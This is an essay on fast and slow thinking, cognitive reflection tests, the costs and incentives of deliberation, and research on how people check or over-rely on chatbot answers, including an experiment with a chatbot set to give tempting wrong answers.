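# How sleep loss, stress, fatigue and distraction affect deliberate reasoning and the checking of AI answers

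## Two kinds of thinking and how experiments tell them apart

Psychologists who study reasoning distinguish fast thinking, which produces an answer with little effort, from slow thinking, or deliberation, in which a person holds information in mind and works on it step by step. Nearly everyone can deliberate, but people often don't. Experimenters have studied how far this depends on whether a person is distracted, hurried, stressed, short of sleep or tired from hours of mental work, and some of their best-known findings have not held up. This also matters for how people use AI systems, because a chatbot's plausible wrong answer goes unnoticed unless somebody stops to examine it.

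The two kinds of thinking are popularly called System 1 (fast) and System 2 (slow), labels that the psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced in 1999. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) gives an example of each. Recognizing your math teacher as she walks into the room uses System 1, because it happens immediately, however tired or unmotivated you are. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator uses System 2. The answer doesn't come to mind immediately, but someone who knows a method and is willing to carry it out will get 138.43.

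To test whether people bother to deliberate, researchers want a problem on which System 1 produces a wrong answer, so neither example is much use.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, since $1.10 splits so naturally into a dollar and a dime. But if the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1.00 more, the bat costs $1.10 and the pair comes to $1.20. To get the right answer, call the price of the ball x. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and

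x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10, so x = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

Frederick combined this problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). If 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5, because each machine takes 5 minutes to make a widget. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and fills a lake on day 48, when did it fill half the lake? The tempting answer is day 24, but the right answer is day 47. He gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly students at American universities. They averaged 1.24 out of 3. A third solved none of the problems, and 17% solved all three.

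Frederick had decent evidence that the tempting answer usually comes first. On paper tests, people crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 beside it, never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of other people would get the problem right, while those who answered 5 guessed 62%, presumably because they had been tempted to answer 10 themselves. People also did much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana cost 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same, but no answer comes as readily to mind.

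### What a wrong answer can mean

*The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), which reports 59 further studies by Andrew Meyer and Frederick, casts doubt on Frederick's 2005 view of the bat-and-ball problem. He had thought that anyone who reflected on "10 cents" for even a moment would see the error, so a wrong answer meant that the person had not reflected. According to figures quoted in the blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), warning people to be careful because many miss this problem raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 23%. Printing a hint that 10 cents was not the answer added between 17 and 23 percentage points, and many people still failed. Asking people to consider whether the answer might be 5 cents raised the share to 31%. When the researchers told people to enter 5 cents, 77% did so.

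Meyer and Frederick therefore split the people who answer 10 cents into the "careless", who correct themselves once they know they are wrong, and the "hopeless", who cannot or will not. Some of the second group are certainly thinking, but they put their effort into defending the error instead of finding it. In an experiment that Meyer describes in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, people solved a version in which the tempting prices were $100 for the bat and $10 for the ball. When asked afterwards whether those two prices differ by $100, three-quarters of the people who had given them as their answer tried to argue that they do. Hardly anyone made that mistake when the experimenters had supplied the prices.

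A second family of tests uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One example is "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore all roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. The same reasoning would lead from "all dogs have tails" and "all cats have tails" to "all cats are dogs." Accepting the first argument because its conclusion sounds right is called belief bias. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic 1983 result, in which people accepted 92% of believable conclusions, whether or not they followed from the premises. They accepted 46% of unbelievable conclusions that did follow and 8% of those that did not.

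Those figures do not necessarily show that people start reasoning only when a conclusion conflicts with their beliefs. Trippas and colleagues reanalyzed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, overall, believable conclusions make people readier to call any argument valid but do not change how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. A belief-bias error may therefore come from this greater readiness to accept the conclusion, with reasoning no worse than usual. The person may also simply be unable to do syllogisms. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a partial safeguard, which pairs each item with a matched one on which logic and belief agree, and counts an error as bias only if the person got the matched item right.

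Base-rate problems give people a description that suggests one answer and proportions that favor another. Suppose a room holds 995 accountants and 5 poets, and one person drawn at random is dreamy and keeps a notebook by the bed. The description suggests a poet, but the odds before reading it were 199 to 1 in favor of an accountant. "Poet" is therefore the better bet only if the description fits poets more than 199 times as often as it fits accountants, which it almost certainly doesn't. However, the scoring depends on how informative the experimenter thinks the description is, and someone who answers "poet" may have considered the proportions and judged the description more informative than the experimenter did.

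### Engagement and capacity

Two different things can go wrong, then. A person may never start to deliberate, which is a failure of engagement, or may try and not manage it, which is a failure of capacity. A little arithmetic makes it clear why counting correct answers cannot separate them. Let e be the chance that a person engages, c the chance of success after engaging, and f the chance that the fast answer was right anyway. Then

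accuracy = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

On a problem like the bat and ball, we can take f as zero. An accuracy of 30% then fits equally well with everybody trying and 30% succeeding, or with 30% trying and all of them succeeding. If a bad night's sleep lowers a group's score from 40% to 30%, we can't tell from the score whether fewer people tried or fewer of those who tried succeeded. The difference matters in practice because a reminder to think might help people who are not trying, but will do little for people who are trying and failing.

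Researchers have looked for extra evidence in three places. The easiest to measure is response time. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 British undergraduates on the CRT. On the bat and ball problem, people who answered correctly took a median of 35 seconds and people who answered 10 cents took 19, as one would expect if the second group had skipped the hard part. The other two problems showed no reliable difference. Across the whole test, the correlation between time spent and answers correct was .181, so time accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. The slowest group on the lily pads problem, with a median of 51 seconds, gave wrong answers other than the tempting one. Stupple and colleagues call them "cognitive wastrels", in contrast to the "cognitive misers" of the standard account. Even 19 seconds is a long time for an answer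 that is supposed to be immediate. A slow response suggests that the person did something effortful, but the experimenter can't tell from the time alone what it was.

Another approach is to have people think aloud while they work. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, used a version of the test without arithmetic. One item asks for your position in a race after you overtake the runner in second place. (The correct answer is second, but first is tempting.) Raters listened for any sign that the speaker reconsidered an answer or gave a reason for or against one. Among students on an American campus, 19.8% of correct answers came without such a sign, and 28.5% of the tempting wrong answers came with one. In the paper's online follow-up, the figures were 31.5% and 24.2%. So the usual assumption that correct answers involve reflection and tempting wrong answers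 don't holds for about seven or eight answers in ten on this test. Thinking aloud did not detectably change people's scores, but the raters agreed only moderately, and they could not hear reflection that people kept to themselves.

The most elaborate method collects two answers to the same problem. In *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, participants saw the opening sentence of a problem for two seconds, then a visual pattern to memorize for another two, and then the full problem. While still holding the pattern in mind, they gave the first answer that came to them. They could then think for as long as they liked and answer again. The pattern is meant to occupy working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. A change from wrong to right is good evidence that deliberation started and succeeded. People who are right both times apparently didn't need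 to deliberate, and experiments of this type have found a surprising number of them. If both answers are wrong, the result is still ambiguous.

### Lasting traits and passing states

Scores on all of these measures vary greatly between people for reasons unrelated to sleep. In Frederick's data, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology averaged 2.18 on the CRT and students at the University of Toledo averaged 0.57. Such differences reflect traits, namely intelligence, skill with numbers, or enjoyment of thinking. Psychologists measure enjoyment of thinking with a questionnaire called the Need for Cognition scale.

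Researchers disagree about which trait the CRT measures. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* argues that it measures a tendency to save effort, which ordinary intelligence tests miss. The *Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource* cites researchers who conclude that the CRT is ultimately an intelligence test. The evidence from hints and response times favors a mixture of the two, with ability playing a larger part than the test's name suggests.

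A state is a temporary condition, and studying its effects requires keeping traits out of the comparison. A survey in which tired people score worse on the CRT would prove little, because people with demanding jobs, young children or poor health may differ from others in many ways besides tiredness. Experimenters therefore either assign people to a state at random (some stay up all night while others go to bed) or test the same people in both conditions. Testing people twice creates another problem, because a trick puzzle doesn't work properly on someone who has already seen it.

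### The dispute over two systems

Some psychologists think the whole distinction is a mistake. Fast thinking is usually described as unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient, and slow thinking as the opposite on every count. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, object that nobody has shown that these features go together. The forum essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts some of their counterexamples. A skilled typist does not consciously monitor each keystroke but never types without intending to. In the bat-and-ball problem, "ten cents" comes to mind whether one likes it or not, but only if one has set out to solve the problem. That answer isn't clearly unconscious, either. According to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a summary of the Meyer and Frederick studies, people are often aware of how they reached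 it, apparently by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10.

Defenders of the distinction had already conceded much of this. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) replaced the word "system", which suggests two separate mechanisms in the brain, with Type 1 and Type 2 processing. They define Type 2 processing by two features: it needs working memory, and it lets a person reason about a supposition while keeping it apart from what they take to be true. Type 2 processing is often slow, conscious and correct, but these features are not part of the definition. Melnikoff and Bargh reply that nothing can be predicted from a defining feature that need not occur with any other, and that the defenders keep returning to the old list of features in their own writing.

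The second complaint is fair, but the first seems too strong, at least for the study of temporary states. If some thinking takes effort and depends on working memory, it should suffer when working memory is occupied or people don't want to make an effort, and experiments can test that. "System 2" is still a useful enough label for this kind of thinking, as long as readers don't take it to mean a distinct part of the brain or assume that effortful thinking is always correct. Evans points out, in a passage quoted in the forum essay, that people can work hard at applying the wrong rule.

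### Effect sizes, intervals and replications

Studies of states such as sleep loss and stress rarely use the same scale. Some count puzzles solved, some measure time in seconds, and others measure the share of an aid's errors that people catch. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. This gives a standardized effect size, usually written *d* (or *g*, with a small correction for small samples). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 puts the average member of the higher group above 58% of the lower group, and a *d* of 0.5 puts them above 69%. Few temporary states produce a difference nearly as large as the one Byrd and colleagues found between people who mentioned having seen some of the puzzles before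 and those who didn't. The first group scored higher by a *d* of 1.13, which puts its average member above 87% of the other group.

Each of these figures is an estimate from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For example, the correlation of .181 between time and accuracy on the CRT came from 391 students. Its 95% interval runs from roughly .08 to .28, so the relation is weak but probably real. With a sample of 40, the same correlation would have an interval from about −.14 to .47, which is consistent with either no relation or a strong one. By the usual convention, a result is "statistically significant" when the 95% interval excludes zero.

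In a small study of 40 people, a correlation has to reach about .31 to count as significant. If the true correlation is .18, every study of that size that finds a significant positive correlation will overstate it. Journals have tended to prefer significant results, so those are the studies that readers see. Researchers add to the overstatement when they try several analyses and report only the one that gave a significant result.

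Preregistration is the main remedy. Before collecting data, researchers file a public, dated plan that fixes the hypothesis, the sample size, the analysis and the grounds for excluding participants. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, preregistered an experiment on the CRT. They calculated that 200 participants in each of three groups would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and ended up with 598 of the planned 600. They also compared men and women and disclosed that this comparison was not in the plan, so readers can treat it as a lead to follow up.

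A preregistered replication repeats another team's procedure on new people, usually many more of them. If it finds an effect near zero, a narrow interval around that estimate rules out any effect large enough to matter, while a wide one barely changes how likely the original claim is to be true.

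## What makes a person start to deliberate

A person deliberates about an answer that has already come to mind only if something makes them doubt it, they are able to do the work, and the work seems worth the effort. A bad night's sleep could interfere with any of these. Doubt and willingness mostly determine whether people start to deliberate, and ability determines how well they can do it. Ability can also affect whether they start, because people who expect to fail have less reason to try.

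Psychologists usually attribute the doubt to a kind of background monitoring. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) compare it to a thermostat, which registers the temperature and turns the furnace on or off. People who feel confident in an answer act on it. If they feel unsure, they hesitate, look for more information or try another approach. If the task seems beyond them, they ask for help or give up.

### Noticing that something is wrong

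Suppose you win a prize if you draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray holds 100, 9 of them red. The small tray gives you a 10% chance and the large one 9%, but many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. If the large tray has 11 red marbles instead, it gives you an 11% chance, so the tempting choice is also the right one.

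Studies of conflict detection compare how people handle two versions of a problem, one where the tempting answer is right and one where it is wrong. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews these studies and concludes that people who fall for the tempting answer generally take longer and feel less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. They seem to sense a problem even though they don't correct it. This also happens when they have to answer quickly or while memorizing something, so sensing the problem apparently needs little working memory. A distracted person may therefore still sense the problem but fail to correct it.

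Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) dispute this, arguing that people who rely on intuition alone will not detect the conflict, and De Neys himself lists later studies that failed to find the effect. Group averages also can't show whether everyone notices the conflict. If a third of the people who chose the wrong tray hesitated for an extra six seconds and the rest didn't hesitate, the group would still be two seconds slower on average.

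Valerie Thompson proposed a broader account in 2009, in which a fast answer comes with a "feeling of rightness" (summarized in Newman and Thompson, 2023, *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*). When the feeling is strong, people tend to accept the answer with little analysis. When it is weak, they are more likely to deliberate. In experiments, people give a first answer, rate how right it feels, and then get a chance to reconsider. Low ratings predict more reconsideration, according to Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), *We know what stops you from thinking forever*.

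The feeling that an answer is right is stronger when the answer comes quickly and easily, and weaker when other answers compete with it. Neither ease nor the lack of a competing answer reliably shows that an answer is true, which is why a wrong answer like "10 cents" can feel so right. A fluent answer from a chatbot might produce a similar feeling, but this research mostly concerns answers that people come up with themselves.

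Some researchers also disagree about whether the feeling is an emotion. In *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, Cortial, Prado and Caparos give emotion a role in triggering deliberation. De Neys thinks people can be conscious of uncertainty without being emotionally aroused by it. If Cortial and colleagues are right, stress or a bad mood could change how often people doubt an answer, as well as how well they think afterwards.

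### De Neys's threshold

In the traditional account, slow thinking monitors fast thinking and intervenes when their answers conflict. De Neys points out that this is circular, because slow thinking must produce an answer before the two can conflict, and by then the person is already deliberating.

His solution is that both answers can come from fast thinking. Adults have spent years working with fractions, so the marble problem may bring "small tray" to mind without effort, alongside "large tray". Give each intuition a strength between 0 and 1, and call them I₁ and I₂. The person's uncertainty is then

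U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|.

Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold, d, and stops when U falls back below it.

Suppose d is 0.7 (all the numbers in this example are made up). For one person, "large tray" has a strength of 0.9 and "small tray" 0.3, so U is 0.4 and she picks the large tray without deliberating. For another person, the strengths are 0.9 and 0.7, so U is 0.8 and he deliberates. If he works out the percentages and "large tray" drops to 0.2, U falls to 0.5 and he stops with the right answer. But he could instead find a bad argument for the large tray that lowers "small tray" to 0.3. U would then fall to 0.4, and he would stop with the wrong answer. This fits the people in Meyer's experiment who argued that $100 and $10 differ by $100. Deliberation can also increase uncertainty, for example when someone looks for a reason to keep the tempting answer and can't find one.

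De Neys offers the formula as a first sketch, and it handles weak intuitions poorly. Two intuitions with strengths of 0.1 give the same maximum uncertainty (U) as two with strengths of 0.9. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths so that conflicts between strong intuitions count for more. However, the product is zero whenever either intuition is missing, so someone with only one weak intuition, or none, would never deliberate. Under the original formula, they correctly would.

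Newman and Thompson object that the model leaves out the feeling of being sure that something is wrong. You may not know the capital of Botswana, but you can be very confident that it isn't Edinburgh. A firefighter may suddenly feel certain that he has to leave a building. De Neys replies that a rejected answer is just a weak one, which leaves uncertainty high and makes the person look for a better answer. That explanation works for the Botswana example, but not very well for the firefighter, who is certain and acts at once.

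Another difficulty is explaining why people stop deliberating. Ackerman and Morsanyi note that if deliberation continued for as long as uncertainty stayed high, anyone with an insoluble problem would be "doomed to think forever". In the model they prefer, people start with a desired level of confidence and lower it as time passes. People also have a time limit, after which they may say they don't know. Ackerman and Morsanyi call De Neys's threshold "mysterious" because he doesn't explain what sets it, and they point out that distraction, time pressure and anxiety all affect how long people reason and what they answer. The main question for research on temporary states is what moves the threshold.

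Pennycook (2023), in *Deliberation is (probably) triggered and sustained by multiple mechanisms*, objects that people facing a hopelessly complicated problem are very uncertain but may not even try to solve it. I find this objection the hardest to answer. De Neys had suggested that the effort of continuing might lower U, his measure of uncertainty. But being sure of an answer is different from not caring enough to find one, and a single number that falls in both cases can't distinguish them, so willingness to deliberate needs to be treated separately.

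### Being able to do the work

A person who doubts an answer still has to be able to work out a better one. De Neys explains that to multiply 220 by 30, you can multiply 22 by 3 to get 66, then attach the two zeros to get 6,600. You have to know the method and remember each result while you carry out the next step. Distraction could make you forget a result, and being willing to make the effort won't help if you never learned to multiply.

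People do more than calculate when they deliberate. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists four functions: controlling a response, generating one, justifying one, and regulation. A person may manage one and fail at another. In the bat-and-ball problem, for instance, someone can hold back the answer "10 cents" but fail to generate another.

### Whether the effort seems worth it

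The best-known formal account of willingness comes from research on cognitive control, which is what people use to pursue a goal against distraction or habit. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word GREEN printed in red and have to name the color of the print. Reading the word is automatic, so saying "red" takes control. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, propose that the brain estimates what control is worth in a given situation:

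expected value of control = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome) − cost of effort.

The sum covers every possible outcome, such as a right answer or a mistake. The probability of each outcome depends on the situation, including the person's internal state, and on how much control the person applies. More control takes more effort, which Shenhav and colleagues treat as unpleasant in itself, citing experiments in which people gave up rewards to avoid demanding tasks.

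Suppose a right answer is worth $10. Skimming the problem gives a 50% chance of getting it, for effort that the person would pay $1 to avoid. Working steadily raises the chance to 80% and the cost of effort to $3, and going over every step raises them to 90% and $5. The average net value is $4 for skimming, $5 for steady work and $4 for going over every step, so steady work is best. If tiredness doubles the cost of effort, the net values fall to $3, $2 and −$1, and skimming is best.

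In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues explained mental effort differently, in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*. People can use working memory and attention for only a few things at once, so using them on one task means giving up the benefits of another. They proposed that the unpleasant feeling of effort signals what people are giving up. If so, proofreading should feel harder with an interesting phone within reach, even though the text is the same. This account is an alternative to the theory that willpower runs out. It holds that people stop because something else has become more worthwhile, so a change in the task or its rewards could get them going again.

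Both accounts have a circularity problem similar to the one De Neys found in the traditional account, because working out whether to think could itself take a lot of thought. De Neys accepts that fast thinking would have to do the calculation, and points to other researchers' suggestions that people learn from experience roughly how much effort thinking takes and what it achieves, and can then easily recall that estimate. These estimates may be badly out of date when a person is unusually tired or using an unfamiliar tool.

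### When a check pays

The same reasoning applies to an answer from somebody else, including an AI system. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, q the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − q) × L, plus c. Checking therefore pays when

p × q × L > c.

To illustrate, suppose 5% of answers are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs $100. A check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4. If it takes $3 worth of time and effort, it pays. Now let tiredness reduce q to 0.5. The check is worth only $2.50, and the person does better to skip it. An observer might call this laziness, but the person's willingness to work for a given return hasn't changed. They have become worse at checking, and so have less reason to do it. (The formula assumes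 that checks never lead people to reject correct answers. If they do, the cost of those mistakes has to come off the benefit.)

But tiredness doesn't necessarily reduce checking. Someone who knows she is impaired may suspect that she gave the AI poor instructions, which raises p. She may also worry that she won't notice an error's consequences in time to limit them, which raises L. Even with q at 0.5, checking is worth its cost again once p exceeds 6% or L exceeds $120. Studies of sleepy operators look for this kind of compensation.

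People act on what they believe these quantities to be, and those beliefs can be wrong. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 1,237 American adults. One group predicted how long simple tasks would take, and another did the tasks either alone or with the chatbot model GPT-4o. People expected AI to save them about 69 seconds per task. Their predictions for unaided work were accurate on average, but AI users took almost a minute longer than predicted. Overall, AI users were no faster than people working alone, although they saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On a logic problem, they took nearly two minutes longer than people working alone, and spent much of their time reading the chatbot's wordy reply.

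But AI did make the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. If people count felt effort as part of c, then checking an AI's answer by redoing the task by hand may seem like a lot of effort, even when it would take no longer than using the AI did. This is a guess, because Yu and colleagues did not study checking.

### A test with incentives

Paying people more for a correct answer raises L. If tired people check less because they don't think it worth the effort, a large enough payment should bring them back to the rested level. If they have become worse at checking, higher pay may lead them to check, but they will still miss errors they would catch when rested. In the example, doubling L to $200 makes a tired check worth $5, so the person checks but still misses half the errors, compared with a fifth when rested.

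In an experiment, a rested group has to receive the same payments, because money may improve everyone's performance. The researchers also need to record whether people checked, separately from whether they found the error. If tired people do better for $200, they may have been checking half-heartedly before, in which case part of the fall in q came from unwillingness. If they do no better, that doesn't prove they lack the capacity, because the payment may have been too small or they may never have doubted the answer. To someone who has no doubt, p seems to be zero, so p × q × L is zero however large L is. Telling people how often the aid is wrong helps to rule out this explanation.

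Critics often complain that researchers can fit cost models to any result after the fact. If tired people check less, researchers can say they became more reluctant to make an effort, and if they check more, that they became more worried about mistakes. Jeffrey Sherman and Samuel Klein raise a similar concern about falsifiability in a commentary on De Neys's model, in which nobody can directly observe the strengths of the intuitions.

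The complaint is justified when researchers infer the costs and beliefs from the very behavior they want to explain. But they can measure or fix these quantities beforehand. They can set p by choosing how many wrong answers the aid gives and telling participants. They can set L with payments, estimate q by requiring everyone to check some items, and find c by asking how much people would pay to avoid a check. With the numbers above, rested people should start checking when L passes $75, and tired people when it passes $120. Tiredness should therefore affect checking when L is between those amounts and have little effect when L is well outside them. People vary, so the change would be gradual, but if tired people checked equally often at $10 and $500, that would be strong evidence against the model.

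### Switch or dial

De Neys's threshold suggests that deliberation is either on or off. Braem, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Learning how to reason and deciding when to decide*, prefer to treat it as a matter of degree. They start from models in which people accumulate evidence for each option and choose when the evidence for one reaches a boundary. For example, habit might favor taking the plane, while concern for the environment favors the train but takes longer to have an effect. Someone with a low boundary books the flight before the environmental concern counts for much. Uncertainty can raise the boundary, which gives slower considerations more time without a separate system having to start up. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023) see little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation.

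De Neys leaves open whether people deliberate by degrees or all at once. He also denies that his model requires two different kinds of thinking. Even if thinking differs only in degree, he argues, psychologists still have to explain what makes people think harder when they already have a plausible answer. Richard Petty, Duane Wegener and Pablo Briñol add, in another commentary on his article, that people may think hard from the start because the matter is important, without first having a fast answer to correct.

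Effort seems to vary by degree rather than being all or nothing. People who answered "10 cents" in the study by Stupple and colleagues took a median of 19 seconds, which is hard to explain if they either didn't think or thought as hard as they could. The expected value of control also depends on how much effort a person makes, and in the invented example tiredness led to skimming rather than giving up. But some ways of checking an AI's answer are all or nothing, such as opening the cited document, and a small drop in effort may be enough for a person to leave it unopened.

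## What counts as checking an AI's answer

Suppose you ask a chatbot when a museum closes, and it answers 6 p.m. You consult the chatbot by asking, trust it if you expect it to be right, follow it if you plan your afternoon around 6 p.m., and check it if you look at the museum's website first. Trust doesn't determine whether people follow or check an answer. Someone who distrusts chatbots may still follow the answer because looking it up is a nuisance, while a long journey may lead someone to check even if they trust the chatbot. A person who checks a right answer ends up following it, just like a person who didn't check.

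*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable action. Checking is harder to observe because much of it happens in people's heads. Experimenters usually try to infer it from whether a person's final answer matches the AI's.

### Omission and commission errors

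Psychologists were studying this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. They use "complacency" for monitoring an aid too little, as when an operator stops looking at the gauges because the alarm has always caught faults. "Automation bias" means using an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. An operator makes an omission error by missing a fault because the alarm stayed silent, and a commission error by shutting the wrong valve because the aid indicated it. Chatbot users can make both errors. A lawyer who asks for the risky clauses in a contract makes an omission error if she doesn't notice that the chatbot left one out, and a commission error if she strikes out a harmless clause on its advice.

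Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed with the automated aid for the operator's attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The aids in those experiments did not give explanations in fluent prose or answer questions, so the review is more useful for its concepts than for predicting how people treat chatbots.

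An operator can make a commission error even after looking at the gauges, by dismissing a reading that contradicts the aid or by looking at it without taking it in. Seeing an aid fail doesn't necessarily prevent these errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced missed alarms, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced the misses became less complacent about alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors as before. A sample of 24 could easily hide a moderate improvement, but the result suggests that people learn to watch the particular function that failed.

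### Why following less is not checking better

In a hypothetical example, three people each review the same 100 AI answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A sound decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| Reviewer | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Follow rate | Sound decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 72 | 18 | 90% | 74 |
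| Bob | 48 | 12 | 60% | 56 |
| Carol | 76 | 4 | 80% | 92 |

Bob accepts 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which he could have done without reading any of them. He looks the most skeptical because he has the lowest follow rate, and he rejects 8 wrong answers to Ann's 2, but he also rejects 32 right ones. Carol follows the AI more often than Bob does and catches twice as many errors. Discrimination is the share of right answers a person accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Carol scores 95 − 20 = 75 percentage points, while Ann and Bob both score zero. Someone who accepted every answer unread would make 80 sound decisions, more than Ann or Bob.

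*AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes a similar split in recent decision theory between "reliance loss", which concerns how often people delegate, and "discrimination loss", which concerns whether they can identify the cases where the AI does better than they would. A warning that AI makes mistakes could make Ann act like Bob without improving her judgment. If tired people accepted fewer of an AI's answers, we would need to know which ones they rejected before calling them careful. Even Carol's score doesn't prove that she checked, since she may have already known the subject.

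### Shaw and Nave's experiment

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured what people do with a chatbot's answers to CRT problems. In the first of their three preregistered experiments, 359 people attempted seven problems in a university laboratory. Of the participants, 121 worked alone, while the other 238 had GPT-4o on the same page and could ask it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions, varied at random from problem to problem, made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants typed in their own answers and were free to ignore the chatbot's.

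Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the problems, 54.4% of those where it was set to be right and 52.8% of those where it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The difference is a discrimination score of about 13 points, which means they distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly.

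People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. These percentages cover every problem, whereas the follow rates cover only the problems on which people opened the chat. When the chatbot was faulty, people opened the chat on 52.8% of the problems and gave its wrong answer on 79.8% of those, which is about 42% of all the problems on which it was faulty.

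Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Their average confidence at the end was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those working alone (*g* = 0.54, 95% interval 0.32 to 0.77). Confidence did not fall reliably as the number of faulty problems rose. Some of the increase was justified, because the chatbot was right about half the time and people with access got roughly 51% of the problems right, about 5 points more than people without it. But their confidence was nearly 12 points higher. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which occurs even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy.

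People who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. Those who did better on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer. People who enjoy thinking consulted the chatbot less, but once they had consulted it, they were not reliably more or less likely to follow its wrong answers.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave observed what they call "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand a defined task to a tool but keep thinking about the problem. An accountant who adds up a column with a calculator still decides which figures belong in it and whether the total is plausible. She would be surrendering if she asked a chatbot whether the accounts were in order and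 signed them because it said yes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the term and bases the distinction on whether the AI's output supports or replaces the user's judgment.

Shaw and Nave build a larger theory on this, in which AI is a "System 3" alongside fast and slow thinking. They also distinguish surrender, which they describe as a general disposition to depend on AI, from automation bias, which they take to concern specific errors. I don't think their data require either idea. A person who follows the chatbot's wrong answer has made a commission error in the established sense, and one can describe everything in the experiment without a third system.

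The distinction between surrendering and offloading is sensible, but Shaw and Nave's way of measuring it is weak. They pooled this experiment with two others, one that added a time limit and one that added payments and feedback, and analyzed the problems where people had consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer. They counted following that answer as surrender (73.2%), and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong.

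All of these categories depend on the person's final answer, not on how they reached it. Someone who worked through the problem, made a mistake and reached the same answer as the chatbot is classed as having "surrendered". Someone who remembered the puzzle from school is classed as having "offloaded", even though she ignored the chatbot.

### How much of the following was surrender?

The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones that come to mind unaided, so we can't distinguish people who had already thought of 10 cents when the chatbot suggested it from people who had no answer in mind. Comparing the groups gives a rough idea of how often people had already thought of the wrong answer. People working alone got 54.2% of the problems wrong, and people with a faulty chatbot got 68.5% wrong. People gave the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it on about 42 of every 100 problems, but the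 chatbot added only about 14 errors per 100. If its wrong answers seldom helped anyone, roughly two-thirds of those 42 errors would have happened anyway. We can attribute the other 14 to the chatbot because the experimenters assigned people to groups at random.

A similar problem arises when the chatbot is right. Someone who reads its explanation, confirms that $0.05 and $1.05 make $1.10, and types in 5 cents has checked the answer. Yet her correct answer still widens the gap between accuracy with a right chatbot and accuracy with a wrong one, which Shaw and Nave treat as the signature of surrender. That gap was 39.5 points in this experiment. It measures how much the chatbot influenced people's answers, whether or not they thought about what they read.

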